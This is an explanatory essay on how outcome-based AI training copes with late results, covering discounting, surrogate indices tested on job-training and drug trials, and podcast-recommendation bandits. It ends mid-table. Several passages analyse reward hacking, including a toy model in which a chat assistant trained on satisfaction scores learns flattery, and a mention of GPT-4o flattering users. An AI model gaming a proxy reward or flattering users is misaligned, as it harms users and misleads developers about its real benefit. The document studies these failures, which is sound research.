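# Delayed outcomes, early indicators and credit assignment in outcome-based AI training

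## Late outcomes and what training uses in their place

In outcome-based training, developers let an AI system attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. But many results come late. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether to leave a salaried job and open a bakery, and the assistant recommends doing it. Within a minute, the user can rate how clear and sensible the answer seems. The user will find out whether the advice was good in about six months, when it is clear whether the bakery has attracted customers or run up debts. A developer who wants to train on the conversation this week can use only the early rating.

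People do act on such answers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalising a language model affects its users over time, describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same research that the users' well-being did not improve. A rating given at the end of the conversation would be a poor guide to whether the advice improved well-being.

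### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most outcome-based training uses reinforcement learning. The system being trained, usually called the agent, takes an action in some situation. It picks the action by a rule called its policy, which in current systems is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. At some point the agent receives a reward, which is a number. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats a chat assistant's language model as the agent and a response to a user's question as an action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final reward. Its length is the number of steps, with one action per step. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode.

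An update is the change that training then makes to the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) names policy-gradient methods as the usual choice for language models, and a small example shows roughly how many of them work. The model writes four answers to one question, and the answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. Training shifts the parameters so that the first answer becomes more probable, in proportion to its margin of 0.4 over the average. It leaves the second alone and makes the other two less probable, in proportion to their shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.3. In symbols, if π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, G is the return and b is the average return, the parameters θ move by

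Δθ = η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s),

where η sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The changed model then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times.

When a reward follows many actions, working out which of them deserve the credit or blame is the problem of credit assignment. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler where a language model does the buying for 90 simulated days. In some versions of the business, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its later orders, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce that customer's volume by two-thirds. A slump in sales can therefore result from purchases made weeks earlier, with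 many unrelated actions in between. Empty shelves make the cause even harder to find, because the sales log doesn't record shoppers who found nothing to buy.

One standard aid is a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given situation. If the estimate drops just after a careless purchase, training can penalise the purchase without tracing all the events that follow. But the estimate is normally learned from episodes whose final results are already known.

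### Discounting

Developers often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return from a given step onward becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at that step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 100, and this is the source of a common rule of thumb: rewards count for about 1/(1 − γ) steps. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000.

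The rule describes a gradual fading, not a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and a large enough reward further out can still make up most of the return. Setting γ = 0 leaves only the immediate reward, while γ = 1 counts every reward in full and is common when a language model's episode ends in a single score.

### Delay, length and horizon

Discounting depends on the number of steps before a reward, not on calendar time. This is easy to overlook because people use "long-horizon" for at least three quantities, which can vary almost independently. Outcome delay is the calendar time from an action until anyone can observe its real result. Episode length is the number of steps in one attempt. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps ahead at which a later reward still influences the update for an action; the designer controls it through γ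 or by cutting off later rewards.

| Task | Outcome delay | Episode length | Optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice, scored on how things turned out | six months | one step | one step |
| A game of Go between two copies of a program | minutes | hundreds of steps | the whole game, if γ is near 1 |
| A quarter in SMB Bench (Bansal and colleagues) | the time the simulation takes to run | 90 simulated days, with up to 60 tool calls on each | everything up to the final grade |

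The choice of γ makes no difference for the career advice, because the episode has only one step and there is nothing to discount. The entire difficulty is that the reward doesn't exist yet. If each token (the word fragment that a language model produces at a time) is counted as a step instead, the episode has hundreds of steps, but they are all over within seconds and the reward is still six months away. In Go, by contrast, assigning credit across a couple of hundred moves is hard, but a program can play an enormous number of games in a day and learn the true result of each.

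SMB Bench has long episodes and a consequence that takes weeks to appear, but those weeks are simulated, so no one has to wait for them. The simulated outcome stands in for the real one. Bansal and colleagues wrote the rule that determines how customers gradually leave, and they acknowledge that their six businesses are variants of one simulated workflow and that none is a live firm. If real restaurants forgave a short delivery more readily than the simulated ones, or left sooner, a model trained in the simulator would learn to protect its customers too much or too little.

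### What it costs to wait

Waiting for real outcomes can make training impractically slow, because reinforcement learning proceeds by successive updates, each of which should be based on the current policy's behaviour. If each update has to wait 60 days for its outcomes, a run of 1,000 updates lasts 60,000 days, or about 164 years. With a one-hour wait, the same run lasts about 42 days. With the bakery's six-month wait, it lasts 500 years.

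Some runs need far fewer than a thousand updates. Bansal and colleagues report one with four updates of 16 partial episodes each. If each update took 60 days, the run would take eight months, which a determined company could tolerate. But the gain from those four updates was modest. On a business the model had not seen before, the trained version earned $1,489 more per quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could well be close to zero.

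Running many episodes in parallel reduces noise but doesn't shorten the wait. If 10,000 people receive advice on the same day, averaging their outcomes cuts the random error to a hundredth of that in a single person's outcome, so each update can be correspondingly larger, but the outcomes still arrive on day 60.

Overlapping the batches shortens the run. If the developer starts a new batch every day without waiting for the earlier ones, the first results arrive on day 60, another set follows each day, and the thousandth update happens on day 1,059, just under three years in. But each day's results come from the policy of 60 days earlier. After the first 60 days of updates, the policy has changed about 60 times by the time its results arrive, so the data may concern advice that the current policy would hardly ever give.

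A statistical correction for this mismatch multiplies each old result by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It works while the two policies remain close, but the ratios compound over many steps. A response of 100 tokens, each only 1.1 times as probable as before, would receive a weight of nearly 14,000 and could outweigh everything else in the batch. Developers therefore cap the weights (Bansal and colleagues cap each token's at 4), which keeps training stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. When the delay runs to months, developers must either wait that long or learn from an out-of-date policy, and neither option is attractive.

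### An early statement of the limit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in general terms in early writing on reward engineering, the task of choosing rewards so that a system that learns to earn them also behaves well. Someone who cares only about human happiness, he wrote, might still want an AI system to work on basic science that one day improves cancer treatment. A reinforcement learner rewarded for happiness would in principle learn to do this by itself, but Christiano argued that no such learner can handle arbitrarily long dependencies. He asked readers to imagine training one over a 40-year horizon.

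Christiano could see only one real approach, which was to base the reward on what an overseer expects to happen. The overseer predicts an action's long-run consequences, judges how good they would be, and gives the reward now. The overseer may first let the action run for a while and use its short-term effects as evidence. Christiano conceded that the learner can then, in some sense, be only as competent as the overseer's reward. He also acknowledged that such forecasts are noisy. If an overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee, does the same for if she doesn't, and subtracts, the result will be mostly error. He suggested asking the overseer to compare two actions directly instead, hoping that the error would shrink along with the difference between them.

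The argument is strong against learning by trial, where the system must act, wait and adjust. It is weaker where the outcomes are already on record, or where skills learnt on short tasks carry over to long ones. A developer can also give a reward immediately, based on a best guess of the outcome, and revise it as more information arrives. This keeps training fast, but by the time of each revision the policy has already learnt from the earlier guess.

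In practice, the guess is often cruder than Christiano had in mind. Anderson and colleagues argue that because well-being changes slowly and is hard to observe at scale, training substitutes plentiful rewards such as engagement, perceived helpfulness and emotional resonance, and optimisation then drifts towards the densest signal. Their paper argues for changing the objective and doesn't test this mechanism, but the mechanism fits the arithmetic above. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add a problem that waiting alone would not solve. People use an AI system alongside everything else in their lives, so a late outcome is hard to attribute to the model; the bakery, for example, may fail because its rent went up. Diaries and panel studies can follow people for long enough to observe late outcomes, but they are difficult to scale, and their findings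 generally appear after developers have built the model.

### Goodhart's law and early indicators

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was concerned with monetary policy in the 1970s. In machine learning the measure is a proxy, any quantity that training rewards in place of what the designer wants. The failure is usually called reward hacking, in which the system obtains high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes reward hacking among the accidents that begin with a wrong objective function. Delay rules out the obvious remedy, which is to reward the real outcome. A designer who wants to reward how the bakery is doing in month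 six must reward something else in week one, and that early indicator is also a proxy, open to the same failure.

Suppose the indicator is how confident users feel about their decision a week later. In past conversations, confidence may have gone along with good results because sound advice produced both. Training on confidence then favours anything that raises it, and plain reassurance may do so more easily than sound advice. The new policy also gives different answers from the old one, so the correlation seen in the old answers may not hold. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* states the premise behind all such training, which is that raising the expected proxy reward should also raise the expected true reward if the proxy is good. How good the proxy remains during training has to be measured, and the results can be discouraging. When Bansal and colleagues optimised daily scores for restocking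 single items, the scores went up but 90-day profit went down, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash link one morning's purchases to the next. That result comes from a single simulator, but the same causes would be present in most real warehouses.

Choosing a later indicator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Denton and colleagues recall that recommender systems first optimised for clicks, views and likes. Platforms then noticed that these diverged from users' longer-term interests and moved to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Continued use is also a proxy, and it can rise because a product is habit-forming.

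Early indicators also appear in proposals meant to ground rewards in the world. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that a user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and that the agent's reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, with the user's satisfaction as a check on the combination. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes this proposal and argues that it won't work, partly because of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. Heart rate and step counts are real measurements, but the user wants to be healthier in a year or ten years, and an agent could raise the step count in ways that do little for that.

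### Ways around the wait

When waiting for the outcome is too slow, every substitute is a proxy, and the aim is to choose the one that does the least damage for a given delay. If the delay is in calendar time, one option is to find older data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, learn to predict the outcome from the measurements, and use the prediction as the reward. Another is foresight feedback, in which people give a rating before anyone knows the consequences and so have to guess. Hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing real or simulated consequences, removes some of the guesswork but requires either waiting or a simulator.

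When the difficulty is the number of steps, a designer can divide the final reward among the steps that led to it, though in a long episode noise means this takes many samples. The designer can also reward intermediate steps directly, which guides the model sooner but gives it more rewards to game. Myopic training instead deliberately ignores later rewards and updates each action only on its immediate or near-term reward. It gives up some performance to avoid reinforcing elaborate schemes that are rewarded only many steps later.

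Finally, a system can learn from outcomes that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains language models to forecast events whose outcomes are now known, and scores each forecast against what happened. The events took just as long to resolve, but training does not have to wait for them because they resolved before it began.

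## Predicting a nine-year result from eighteen months: a job-training experiment

Governments that pay for job training may see people find work within months, but they too must wait years to learn whether those people stay in work. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out when early records can replace the late result, and tested the method on a Californian scheme that researchers had already followed for nine years. The paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, is about evaluating policies, but anyone who rewards an early indicator, including in AI training, relies on the same assumptions.

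### Two datasets and one prediction

The method needs two sets of records. The first comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment (here, the training scheme) and how each person did in the early months. It lacks the late outcome because not enough time has passed. The second set covers different people and includes both the same early measurements and the late outcome, but it need not show who received the treatment. Both sets may also include facts from before the treatment, such as age and past earnings.

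From the older records, an analyst works out what late outcome to expect after any given early history. This expectation is the surrogate index, "surrogate" being the statisticians' word for an early indicator. In symbols,

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the late outcome, S the early indicators and X the background facts. The right-hand side is the average of Y among people in the older records who have the values s and x. The analyst then computes the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index in the treated group minus the average index in the control group.

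Suppose the relationship is linear, and a scheme raises months worked in the first year by 2 and a skills-test score by 1 point. In the older records, each extra month of early work goes with 0.5 more months of work per year a decade later, among people with equal test scores. Each extra test point goes with 0.3 more months, among people with equal early work. The predicted late effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 more months of work per year.

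### Three assumptions

The predicted effect equals the true effect if three conditions hold. One is unconfoundedness, which means that, after adjustment for the background facts, the treated and control groups did not differ beforehand in ways that affect the results. Random assignment ensures this.

Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows someone's early record and background, learning whether that person received the treatment would not change the forecast of the late outcome. Statisticians call this condition the Prentice criterion, after the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who proposed it in 1989. It fails if the treatment affects the late outcome in a way that the early indicators don't reflect. For example, smaller classes may raise adult earnings partly through non-cognitive skills that test scores don't fully measure.

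Surrogacy can also fail when an unrecorded factor affects both the early indicator and the final outcome. Suppose good health helps people find work and keep it, but the data don't include health. If a scheme places less healthy people in jobs, they will look the same in the data as other employed people but be more likely to drop out of work later. An index fitted to people who found jobs without help would then overstate the scheme's benefit.

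Comparability means that people with the same early record and background have the same range of late outcomes in both datasets. The older records must also include people whose early histories resemble those in the experiment. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without saying so.

The analyst can fill in the missing late outcomes with a forecast, because surrogacy lets the same forecast serve treated and untreated people, and comparability lets it come from the other dataset. But these two datasets alone can't contradict the three assumptions taken together, because no one's record contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Checking the assumptions requires a case in which someone waited to measure the late outcome.

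### The California test

GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, and the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it. Athey and colleagues used Riverside county as their experiment, with 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its late results. For the older records, they pooled 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and ignored who had received the programme. Riverside had a different population from the other sites and urged people to take any job they could find, while the others put more weight on training.

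The late outcome was the share of 36 quarters, or nine years, in which a person had a job. In Riverside, the programme raised this share by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues predicted this effect using indices built from employment, earnings and welfare receipt over progressively longer early periods. The table compares their forecasts with naive ones made by assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

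| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Forecast from the index (points) | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

After six quarters, the index is within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the naive estimate is nearly double the true effect. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, and the index adjusts for this using records from the other sites, which show how far early employment tends to last. The naive method needs about 25 quarters of data to get close to the true effect. For earnings, the six-quarter index predicts a gain of $239 per quarter, compared with a true gain of $249.

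The forecast also has a smaller standard error than the direct nine-year measurement, by 35% according to the abstract. The detailed results suggest a somewhat larger reduction, with a standard error of 0.6 points for the six-quarter index and either 1.0 or 1.2 for the direct estimate. The forecast can be more precise because it leaves out whatever happens to people after month 18 for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as an illness in year seven. Leaving out later events is safe only if surrogacy holds. If the programme affects later outcomes in ways the early records don't capture, the index also leaves out part of the programme's effect, and the standard error doesn't reflect that bias.

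Athey and colleagues had the nine-year results, so they could test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy did well with six quarters of data. Among Riverside residents with the same six-quarter record, the treatment group later worked only 0.4 points more than the rest, with a standard error of 0.8. With only one quarter of data, the gap was 5.2 points and clearly significant.

The comparability assumption failed its test, because later employment among Riverside residents was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a gap three times its standard error. The forecast was still accurate, and the paper's formula for the bias suggests why. If everyone in Riverside falls short of the prediction by the same amount, the error appears in both the treated and the control average and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The error would not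 cancel if the shortfall were concentrated among people with the kind of early record that the programme produces.

Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of possible effects when they dropped one assumption at a time. The effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include the possibility that the programme reduced employment, so much of the narrow forecast's precision comes from the assumptions.

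The choice of six quarters also benefits from hindsight. An analyst at the time would have seen the forecast rise with every new quarter and could not have known that it was about to level off. In an earlier version of *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) describe a check that analysts can run in real time, comparing the index's predictions for each year with the actual results as the years pass. They estimate that researchers could have trusted the index within three to four years, which is much sooner than nine years but at least twice the 18 months in the headline result.

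### Nine longer trials

The result from a single programme could be luck. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials in development economics, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. For each trial they hid the late outcomes, predicted them from earlier survey rounds, and compared the resulting estimate of the treatment effect with the one based on the actual late outcomes. They fitted the index to the trial's own control group, which largely removes the concern about comparability, so a failure of surrogacy is the most likely cause when a forecast is wrong.

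All ten versions of the method tested underestimated the late effects on average. The shortfall ranged from 0.049 to 0.069 standard deviations of the outcome, although for some versions it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, so the average forecast was between a third and a little over half of the true average.

Individual forecasts varied a good deal around that average. For the version that Bernard and colleagues study most closely, the typical error was 0.102 standard deviations, about as large as the average effect. Correcting every forecast for the average shortfall would reduce this only to 0.089. The forecasts' standard errors were on average 52% of those in the direct long-run estimates, so someone who looked only at the standard errors would have trusted the forecasts far too much.

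Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations for why the estimates were too low. The first is that the index may omit some of the ways a treatment works. Deworming, for example, may raise a child's later income partly through schooling, which the surveys recorded, and partly through social and emotional skills, which they may not have. If both help, an index that includes only schooling will understate the total effect. The second explanation is that the predictions vary much less than real outcomes do. This seems weaker as a general explanation, because any forecast of a noisy outcome varies less than the outcome does, and under surrogacy that would not change the difference between group averages. Methods that deliberately shrink their weights could add some bias, but ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink them, underestimated the effect by almost the same amount.

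The index's accuracy in predicting late outcomes among untreated people had no clear relation to its accuracy in estimating treatment effects. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, with no consistent difference in the bias of the estimated effects. An index can predict income well from facts that the treatment doesn't change, and so be useless for judging the treatment. Machine-learning developers who build a reward from old data usually check its accuracy on held-out data first, and that check can miss this problem.

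The trials were probably an easy sample in at least one respect. Researchers tend to pay for a long follow-up when the early effects are significant and look likely to last, and such effects are easier to predict. Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the forecasts as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but the forecasts can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this can happen. Suppose the welfare offices in the older records gave further help to people who did well early on. If that help improved their long-run outcomes, an index based on those records would overstate how much early success matters, and its forecasts would be too high for a new programme without the further help.

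### The surrogate paradox

All these errors are in the estimated size of an effect. In the surrogate paradox, the estimate also has the wrong sign, because a treatment improves the indicator but worsens the outcome, even though the two were positively correlated in past data.

The best-known example comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, called these beats a risk factor for sudden death and noted that nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats in many patients. CAST randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug to stay on it or take a placebo.

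The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5.

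In a linear model, a treatment's total effect is its effect through the indicator plus its effect by every other route. If reducing extra heartbeats saved one patient in a hundred but the drug killed six in a hundred by another route, it would cause five extra deaths per hundred while the indicator improved. Alternatively, the extra beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do nothing to offset the drug's harm. The 1991 report concluded that the mechanism remained unknown.

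More indicators would not necessarily have helped. The same report found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks, chest pain or the need for a pacemaker. An index combining all of these with the count of extra beats would have improved in patients taking the drugs, because only the beats changed. Wide use of the drugs had not exposed the danger either, and it took a randomised comparison that counted deaths to do so. Drug-company records on more than 3,000 patients had given no sign of it, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a journal article on the interim results.

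### Measuring with an index and training against it

The people who designed GAIN in the 1980s had never seen the index that Athey and colleagues later applied to it, so they could not have designed the programme to raise that index. Training a policy on an index, however, adjusts the policy to raise it, and a toy model shows how much difference that makes.

Suppose the early indicator for a chat assistant's answer is a satisfaction score equal to quality plus flattery, and the user's late benefit equals quality alone. In past conversations, quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. Flattery varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the old assistant flattered everyone about equally. The best linear prediction of benefit multiplies the score by

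Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(flattery)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99,

and it accounts for 99% of the variation in benefit. By any usual standard this is a superb index.

The index also works well for measuring the effect of a change. Suppose the developer tries a change that makes answers more thorough. This raises quality by 0.5 and, as a side effect, flattery by 0.02. The index predicts a gain of 0.99 × 0.52, or about 0.51, close to the true gain of 0.50.

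Suppose the developer now trains the policy on the index, and the policy has two adjustable parameters. Raising the first by one unit improves quality by 0.1, because better answers are hard to produce, and raising the second by one unit increases flattery by 1. Gradient methods move each parameter in proportion to its effect on the reward, so the flattery parameter moves ten times as far as the quality parameter. By the time flattery has risen by 3, the quality parameter has moved by 0.3 and quality has improved by 0.03. The index has risen by 3.0, about a hundred times the real improvement in quality.

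Strong selection alone would not cause this. If the developer took 1,000 answers from the old assistant and kept the one with the highest score, that answer would nearly always be high in quality. Assuming bell-shaped variation, its quality would on average be about 3.2 above the mean and its flattery only 0.03 above. Training fails because it can produce kinds of answers that are rare in the old data.

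Training violates what Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, because knowing which policy wrote an answer changes the forecast even when the score is the same. A score of 3 indicates a quality of about 3 if the old policy wrote the answer, but a quality near 0 if the trained policy did. Comparability also fails, because the link between score and benefit in past conversations no longer holds in the new ones. There is little past data on such high scores, too, since only about one old conversation in 800 scored as high as the new policy's average.

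Unconfoundedness still holds, which makes the failure easy to miss. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 10,000 users to the old or the new assistant and compares the average index. The experiment would show a gain of 3.0 with a standard error of about 0.02, and this would be a sound estimate of the effect on the index. If each unit of flattery also reduced the user's benefit by half a unit, the past data would look almost the same, but the trained policy would leave users about 1.5 units worse off. Training would then have produced a surrogate paradox. Real training can also reward flattery, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

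Athey and colleagues give an example of this problem from advertising. In past data on informative advertisements, clicks correlate with purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would misjudge it. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the seller's website, and they likewise suggest using several exams to limit "teaching to the test". This helps when the advertisement wasn't designed to raise the index. If an AI is trained to raise the index, it is also trained to raise each added indicator, so the additions help only as long as the easiest way to raise them all is to serve the user.

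A separate measure of flattery would solve the toy problem in principle, because the correct index is the score minus flattery. But the old data contain so little variation in flattery that its weight is hard to estimate. If late benefits also include random noise with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the weight from 100 past conversations gives a standard error of about 1, as large as the weight. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.1, which would be good enough. The developer would still need to think of measuring flattery before training begins.

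### A library of tested indices

Athey and colleagues accept that readers may doubt surrogacy in any single application. They propose a public library of indices, in which researchers would record the smallest set of early indicators that reproduced the long-term effect across many studies with known long-term results. If six quarters of employment and earnings data predicted the results of many job-training programmes, evaluators of the next one could use those six quarters with some confidence. GAIN provides a first entry. In the 2019 version of the paper, an index estimated in Riverside also reproduced the pattern at the other sites, with small effects in Los Angeles and moderate ones in Alameda and San Diego.

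In a related practice, medical statisticians judge an indicator by whether, across a set of trials, treatments that improve it also improve the outcome. This is a much harder test than whether the indicator and the outcome are correlated among patients. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) extends this approach to indices that combine complex indicators and to trials that enrolled different kinds of people.

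A library would be slow to build because every entry requires waiting out the full delay. Four sites of one programme in one state are a small start, and the nine development trials suggest that many entries would show a poor match. Entries can also go out of date as labour markets change. Some of the most useful entries may not exist. In 2019, Athey and colleagues left open whether any set of childhood measurements can stand in for adult earnings.

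The greater difficulty for an AI developer is that a library entry covers only treatments like those already tested. If a library approved click counts after tests on a hundred informative advertisements, that approval would not make them a reliable measure for clickbait. Training a policy on an index creates a new treatment with every update and pushes the policy towards whatever the index overvalues. The developer could follow a sample of each new policy's users until their late outcomes arrive, then refit the index. Bandit methods for recommendation similarly learn from partial outcomes while the full ones are still coming in. But with a six-month delay, each correction would be based on a policy that training had long since changed.

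## Learning before the reward arrives: podcast recommendations

A delayed result is less of a problem if it builds up gradually, because part of it is visible early. Spotify relies on this when it recommends podcasts. It wants to suggest shows that people will keep returning to, so it measures success by the number of days a listener plays a show in the 60 days after first trying it. A show released today won't have a complete score for two months, but Spotify has to decide now whether to recommend it.

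*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that learns from each day of listening as it comes in. An extended paper with the same main title (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical analysis and a live test. In the Spotify data that both papers use, listeners played the median show on 3.4 days, and the middle half of shows ranged from 2.6 to 4.6. Shows varied more within categories than between them. Knowing that a new show is a comedy therefore does little to predict how well it will do, and the system has to try it on some listeners to find out.

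### Trying shows while learning about them

In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the reward only for the action it chose. Here, each action is recommending a show. The program's regret is the reward it would have received by always choosing the best action minus the reward it actually received. To keep regret low, it must try unfamiliar shows often enough to find the good ones, without recommending bad ones too often.

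Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this by keeping an estimate of each show's average reward and a margin of uncertainty around it. For each recommendation, the program draws a random value for each show from the distribution these define, then recommends the show with the highest value. A show with a mediocre estimate but a wide margin sometimes gets the highest value, so the program keeps testing it. As data accumulate, the margins narrow and the program stops recommending the weak shows.

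Much of the research on delayed rewards assumes that nothing is visible until the whole reward arrives. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025), for example, models each reward as arriving after a random delay, with no signals in between. Zhang and colleagues use the term "progressive feedback" for Spotify's situation, in which each listener's daily results make the final reward easier to predict as they accumulate.

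### Updating a forecast from partial results

The impatient bandit begins with complete listening histories from older shows. Each history records whether a person played a show again on each of the 59 days after first playing it. The method uses these histories to estimate the typical course of listening, how much shows differ from it, and how much listeners to the same show differ from one another. It also estimates how strongly listening on one day correlates with listening on another. These estimates form the prior, the belief about a new show before anyone has played it.

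A Bayesian filter then updates the belief each day, using however many days of data each listener has provided so far. If the filter looks at only one early measurement, such as average listening in the first week, the update is

new forecast = old forecast + C / (P + N) × (observed − expected),

new variance = old variance − C² / (P + N).

P is the variance of the true first-week average across shows, and N is the random error in the observed average. C is the covariance between the true first-week average and the 60-day reward, which measures how strongly the two go together.

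Suppose past shows have averaged 3.4 days of listening over the full 60 days, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 1.0 day in the first week, with a standard deviation of 0.4. P is then 0.4² = 0.16. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, C is 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.48. A new show's first 100 listeners average 1.5 days in the first week. If individual listeners vary with a standard deviation of 2 days, N is 4/100 = 0.04. The forecast for the 60-day reward rises by 0.48/0.20 × 0.5 = 1.2, to 4.6 days. Its variance falls from 2.25 to about 1.10, a standard deviation of 1.05.

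The program can now draw from this belief. If the only alternative is an established show with a forecast of 5.0 days and a standard deviation of 0.3, the new show's draw is higher about 36% of the time. A program that always picked the highest forecast would never recommend the new show, so it might never learn whether that show was better.

Later days can reverse the early impression. Suppose that by day 60 the same 100 listeners have averaged only 2.9 days. If listeners differ in the same pattern as shows do, but with all the variances 25 times as large, the forecast drops to 3.0 days with a standard deviation of 0.67. The good first week no longer affects the forecast, because the complete result already includes any information it could add.

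### How much the early days are worth

Zhang and colleagues measure the usefulness of partial results by their mutual information with a show's true average reward. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They call this measure the value of progressive feedback, or VoPF, and count only what the partial results add to the rewards that are already complete. With bell-shaped distributions, it equals

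VoPF = ½ ln(variance without the partial results / variance with them).

In the example, this is ½ ln(2.25/1.10), or about 0.36. The paper proves an upper limit on the average regret per recommendation on any given day:

regret ≤ e^(−VoPF) × σ √(2K ln K / (σ²/s² + n)) + a small rounding term.

K is the number of shows, n is the number of recommendations old enough to have a complete reward, σ is the standard deviation of the reward among listeners to one show, and s is the standard deviation of the true average reward across shows. A VoPF of 0.36 multiplies the main term by 0.70.

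If the partial results are uninformative, VoPF is zero and the bound is the usual one for Thompson sampling with delayed rewards. In that case, adding more listeners per day doesn't help during the first 60 days, because none of their rewards is complete. If the first day's result predicts the reward perfectly, the algorithm behaves as though there were no delay.

The bound is more useful for showing how regret shrinks with better early information than for predicting how large it will be. With 200 shows, s = 1.5 and no complete rewards, the main term before the VoPF reduction is about 69 days, which is more than the 59 days on which a listener could return. Simulations with artificial data give better evidence that VoPF is a useful measure. In these, Zhang and colleagues compared the impatient bandit with a version that waited for complete rewards, and the logarithm of the ratio between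 the two algorithms' regrets closely followed VoPF over time.

VoPF depends on the shows and listeners, not the algorithm, so a developer can estimate it from old data and compare early signals before deploying anything. The estimate assumes new shows will resemble old ones.

### Tests on recorded listening

Both papers fitted the prior to 200 shows released between September and December 2021, then tested the method on 200 released between January and March 2022. According to the fitted prior, with unlimited listeners, eight days of data would explain half of the variation in average reward between shows, and a month would explain 95%.

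For the decision test, McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations. Each time an algorithm picked a show, the simulator drew the history of a real listener to that show. The comparison had four versions of Thompson sampling, which differed only in the data they used:

| Version | What it learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient bandit | every daily result as it arrived | regret fairly close to the oracle's |
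| Delayed | complete rewards only | poor choices for the first 60 days |
| Day-two proxy | whether the listener returned the next day | regret levelled off and stayed high |
| Oracle | the full history, immediately | lowest regret, but impossible in practice |

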